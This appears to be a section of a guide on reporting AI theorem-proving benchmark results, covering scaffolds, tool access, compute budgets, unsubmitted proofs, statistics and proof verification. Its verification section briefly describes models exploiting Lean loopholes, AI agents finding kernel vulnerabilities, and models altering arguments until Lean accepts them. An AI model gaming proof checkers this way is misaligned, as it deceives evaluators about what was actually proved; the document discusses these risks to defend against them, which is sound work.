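| MerLean | Scaffold with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Anthropic's proof-writing instructions for Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Scaffold with the open-weight model Kimi K3 | 0 |

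Three of the five entrants used GPT-6 Astra, and they solved nine, seven and four problems. So a headline that GPT-6 Astra "solved nine of ten research problems in one shot" would be badly misleading, even though ProofCouncil, which solved nine, used that model. A report should name the scaffold and every model in it, with versions and reasoning settings, and use "single-shot" only for a single answer from one model.

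The version of the test matters too. First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's entrant had each solved two more problems than in the previous round. But the new round allowed solutions of up to 12 pages instead of 8 and used a new scoring scale, so the two extra problems don't measure how much the systems improved. For the same reason, *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against combining the two rounds into one success rate.

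### List what each entrant could use

On the ProofBench leaderboard, Harmonic's prover Aristotle scores 86% and the general-purpose model Kimi K3 scores 87%. Vals AI obtained these nearly equal scores under quite different conditions. Kimi worked in the standard 40-turn loop without internet access. Aristotle ran on Harmonic's own system, could search the web and prove separate helper lemmas, and used a newer version of Lean and Mathlib.

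Vals AI couldn't switch off Aristotle's web search, and found that Aristotle had used it on 60 of the 100 problems. Aristotle solved 86 problems in total, including all 40 on which it didn't search, so it must have solved 46 of the other 60. These results don't show whether searching helped or hurt, because Aristotle may have searched mainly when a problem was hard. To find out, someone would have to run Aristotle on the same problems without web access.

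Helper lemmas mattered most on a theorem about the dimension of intersections in algebraic geometry. Aristotle wrote about 450 lines of supporting theory before proving the theorem. Three Claude models have perfect scores, so they must have proved this theorem too, even without separate lemmas.

Access to the literature can also change what a test measures. In First Proof's second round, three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting the problem author's published proof of a similar theorem. Several solutions reused the author's wording. The systems could fetch papers during the test, but they may also have learned this one in training. In the third round, three of the five entrants had web search, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

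### Report the budget and compare at equal cost

AxProverBase and Hilbert have nearly the same score on PutnamBench, although Hilbert's token limit was far higher. The token figures given earlier are limits per problem, and AxProverBase used only 1.4 million tokens on average. Requena and colleagues compared the two systems at the same limit of 1 million tokens per problem. AxProverBase solved about 40% and Hilbert about 15%, a difference that the final scores don't show.

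Leaderboards often make such comparisons impossible. In January 2026, the PutnamBench leaderboard listed some budgets in dollars and others in days of chip time, numbers of attempts or tool calls. One entry just had the word "MEDIUM". The most useful entries were three for AlephProver, which had results for three spending limits:

| Spending limit per problem | Average spent | Problems solved (of 672) |
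|---|---|---|
| $100 | $23 | 500 |
| $400 | $54 | 637 |
| $1,400 | $68 | 668 |

If the averages cover all 672 problems, each additional proof cost about $150 when the limit rose from $100 to $400, and about $300 when it rose from $400 to $1,400. A report should include both the limit and the average cost, because the average is far below the limit in every row.

A higher score on a second run with a larger budget may come from luck rather than the budget. AlephProver's ProofBench score rose from 99 to 100 after Vals AI raised its spending cap. The higher cap is the likely explanation, because Vals AI had already rerun the missing problem three times with the old cap of $75, and AlephProver failed each time. But no other entrant got a second run, even though several had also missed only one problem.

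Gains from a new method can disappear when the methods being compared get the same compute budget. Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, tested LEGO-Prover, which works in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and saves lemmas for use in later proofs. Its developers had compared it with a simpler method by number of attempts, although each LEGO-Prover attempt used much more compute. Berlot-Attwell's team reran both methods on problems from miniF2F, then cut LEGO-Prover's compute budget to match the simpler method's.

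| Model | Simpler method | LEGO-Prover, full budget | LEGO-Prover, equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8% | 30.6% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 29.0% | 15.7% |

With o3-mini, LEGO-Prover cost $218 at its full budget, while the simpler method cost $16.50. At equal cost, LEGO-Prover was clearly better only with Llama. The team found almost no cases where LEGO-Prover reused a saved lemma, so its gains probably came from the extra computation.

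The table doesn't show that LEGO-Prover is worse in general. The tests with o3-mini and Qwen used only about 24 problems, so the four-point deficit for o3-mini is about one problem. The team also lowered LEGO-Prover's budget instead of raising the other method's, so we don't know which method would solve more problems for $218.

The choice of unit can also affect the result. Li and Li compared repair with fresh attempts, and repair looked much worse when they counted input tokens as well as output tokens. Money is often the most useful unit, but prices change, so a report should include token counts too.

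Comparing systems at equal cost is harder without a proof checker. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 for its nine First Proof solutions, and GPT-6 Astra cost $36 for its seven. For ProofCouncil's price, First Proof could have run Astra about 52 times. In Lean, that would be the obvious comparison, because the checker could identify any valid proof among the attempts. With written proofs, someone would also have to choose which of the 52 answers to each problem to submit, perhaps with another model as the judge.

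### Separate failed proofs from missing ones

DeepSeek V4 scores 16% on ProofBench, but according to Vals AI, nearly every proof it submits is correct. It usually uses up its 40 turns without submitting anything. The scaffold shows the model a turn counter, warns it during the last ten turns, and offers only the submission tool on the final turn.

Vals AI concludes that DeepSeek V4 is better described as unable to stop working than as unable to do mathematics. This may be right, but a high success rate among submitted proofs is weak evidence for it. The model can compile a proof before submitting it, so almost any submitted proof should be correct. In runs where it submitted nothing, the model may not have found a proof at all. Counting how many of those runs' logs contain a complete proof that compiled could help settle this.

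Evaluators can avoid the problem by having the scaffold accept any complete proof that passes the checks, as AxProverBase does. If submitting is part of the test, the report should give the number of submissions as well as the score, because readers could easily mistake poor time management for weak proof ability.

Sometimes a model has a good reason not to submit an answer. In First Proof's third round, scores ranged from −1 to 1, and a missing answer counted as 0. Siege submitted answers to only five of the ten problems and solved three. MerLean solved four, but a mathematician who has to read every answer might still prefer Siege. Declining to answer is less valuable in Lean, where a computer can easily reject a bad proof.

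Technical faults should be reported in their own category. In First Proof's second round, one system produced no answer to one problem because of a technical issue, which is not evidence of whether it could have solved that problem.

### Check that accepted proofs are real

Lean's standard checks are enough for honest work, but a model under pressure to succeed may find a loophole. The Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious and recommends a tool called comparator, which works as follows:

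1. The evaluator writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file.
2. Comparator compiles the model's proof in a sandbox, where the model's code shouldn't be able to tamper with the evaluator's computer.
3. Comparator exports the finished proof and checks it outside the sandbox, with Lean's kernel, an independent checker or both.
4. It confirms that the proof is of the theorem in the trusted file and uses only permitted axioms.

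The evaluator still has to decide which axioms to permit. Lean has three standard ones, which many ordinary proofs in Mathlib use. The tactic `native_decide` is a harder case because it proves a claim by running compiled code. The kernel doesn't check that computation, so the proof also relies on Lean's compiler. An earlier version of ProofBench's grader rejected such proofs, but Vals AI reversed this because the instructions had only forbidden new axioms. The decision changed the scores of seven models by one problem each, and the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard is also one problem.

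The same instructions could have a different effect in a newer version of Lean. Since version 4.29, `native_decide` has added a separate axiom for each computation, so using it would seem to break a rule against new axioms. Instructions should name the tactic, and a strict test should forbid it because external checkers can't verify proofs that use it.

Even a harmless Lean update can change which axioms a theorem depends on. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-line theorem that, with the same code, depends on two standard axioms in Lean 4.35 and all three in Lean 4.36. A grader should therefore permit any of the three standard axioms rather than require a particular list.

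The kernel itself is also a possible weak point. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in it, and Lean's developers investigated several kernel bugs in August 2026. Lean 4.35 introduced the command `lake check --paranoid`, which also checks a proof with four other kernels, so a false proof would have to get past every kernel.

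None of these tools can check whether the formal statement is the intended one. Mistakes in statements can greatly distort a score, as Sosso, Arora and Spitters found when they audited the CLEVER benchmark in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026). In CLEVER, a model has to write a formal specification of a program, and then the program itself, with proofs that both are correct. The model's specification must be provably equivalent to a human-written reference. Sosso and colleagues found apparent errors in 80 of the 161 references, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding.

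In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 passed the specification stage on 59 of the 161 tasks, or 37%. On the 80 tasks that the audit found sound, it passed 58, or 73%. Errors in the benchmark therefore reduced the model's overall pass rate to about half its rate on sound tasks. Even on the sound tasks, some correct specifications failed because the English description had more than one reasonable interpretation.

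Lean code that accompanies a research paper may also fail to match the paper. Xena reports that OpenAI released 290 papers with Lean code in October 2026, and that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. For example, one paper's main result is a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Counting every file that compiles as a verified paper would therefore overstate the number of verified results.

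Checking a statement can be a lot of work. Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions that aren't in Mathlib, and according to Xena, there is no known claim that anyone has checked them all carefully. Short benchmark problems are much easier to check, so evaluators have little excuse not to have an expert read each one.

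A valid Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that an accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that a model translating an argument into Lean can change it until Lean accepts the result. Someone therefore has to grade the written argument separately if it is part of the test, but not if the test is only whether the model can prove a given formal statement.

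### Work out how much the numbers could vary

Gemini solved none of Ammanamanchi's 100 Lean tasks with one attempt at each. If its chance of success on similar tasks is p, the probability of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That equals 5% when p is about 3%, so the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. As a rule of thumb, if n attempts produce no successes, the upper limit is about 3/n. By the same reasoning, a model with a perfect score on ProofBench could still fail up to about 3% of similar problems.

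Small benchmarks leave even more uncertainty about differences. On Lean-IMO-Bench's Basic set, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6 of 30 problems with fresh attempts and 11 with LEAP's revision loop. The success rates are 20.0% and 36.7%, a difference of 16.7 percentage points. A rough 95% interval for the difference is

0.167 ± 1.96 × √(0.200 × 0.800/30 + 0.367 × 0.633/30)

which runs from about −6 to +39 points. Taken alone, these totals are compatible with no improvement or with a very large one.

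This formula treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of problems. Since both methods attempted the same 30, the evaluator can learn more from the problems that only one method solved. Suppose revision solved all six problems that fresh attempts had solved, plus five more. If the methods were equally good, each of those five would be equally likely to be solved by either method alone, and the chance of the same method solving all five would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. But if revision alone solved eight and fresh attempts alone solved three, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be 23%. The totals are 11 and 6 in both cases, so evaluators should publish each method's result on every problem.

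First Proof's results are even less certain. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Even if ProofCouncil solved everything that Astra did, they differ on only two problems, and one of two equally good systems would solve both of those half the time. ProofCouncil also beat OpenAI's entrant by two problems in the previous round, which makes a real advantage more likely. But the evidence that it is better is still weak, and it cost 52 times as much.

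Large gaps don't need such careful statistics. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 6 to 163 of 230 AutoformBench tasks, an improvement of 68 percentage points, with a rough interval of 62 to 74.

These intervals only describe how the score might vary on similar problems. The same model can also score differently when rerun on the same problems. In Ammanamanchi's study, the apparent gain from compiler feedback was two tasks or five, depending on the run. Running the whole test at least three times would give some idea of this variation.

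### A reporting template

A report should first state the model and date, the scaffold, the tools, the versions of Lean and Mathlib, and the rules for accepting a proof. It should then give three results for the same model and problems. The example figures are invented for a test in which a single attempt costs 10 cents.

| Result | How to measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-shot | Make several independent attempts at each problem without tools, and average the success rate. | 4% |
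| Resampling at equal cost | Make fresh attempts until one succeeds or the cost reaches the scaffold's spending cap. | 11% with a cap of $5, or up to 50 attempts |
| Success against budget | Run the scaffold and record the share of problems solved at several caps. | 15% at $1, 38% at $5, 46% at $20 |

In this example, the scaffold's real advantage at $5 is 27 percentage points. Comparing its best score with the single-shot score would give 42.

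The evaluator can draw the whole curve from one run at the highest cap by recording what each proof cost and counting how many cost less than each lower cap. For example, AlephProver's second run on ProofBench had a cap of $500, but only one proof cost more than $75, so the same run also gives a score of 99 for a $75 cap. This method can fail if the model is shown its budget and adjusts its work to fit, as may happen with the turn counter in ProofBench's standard loop. In that case, the evaluator should run the test separately at each cap.
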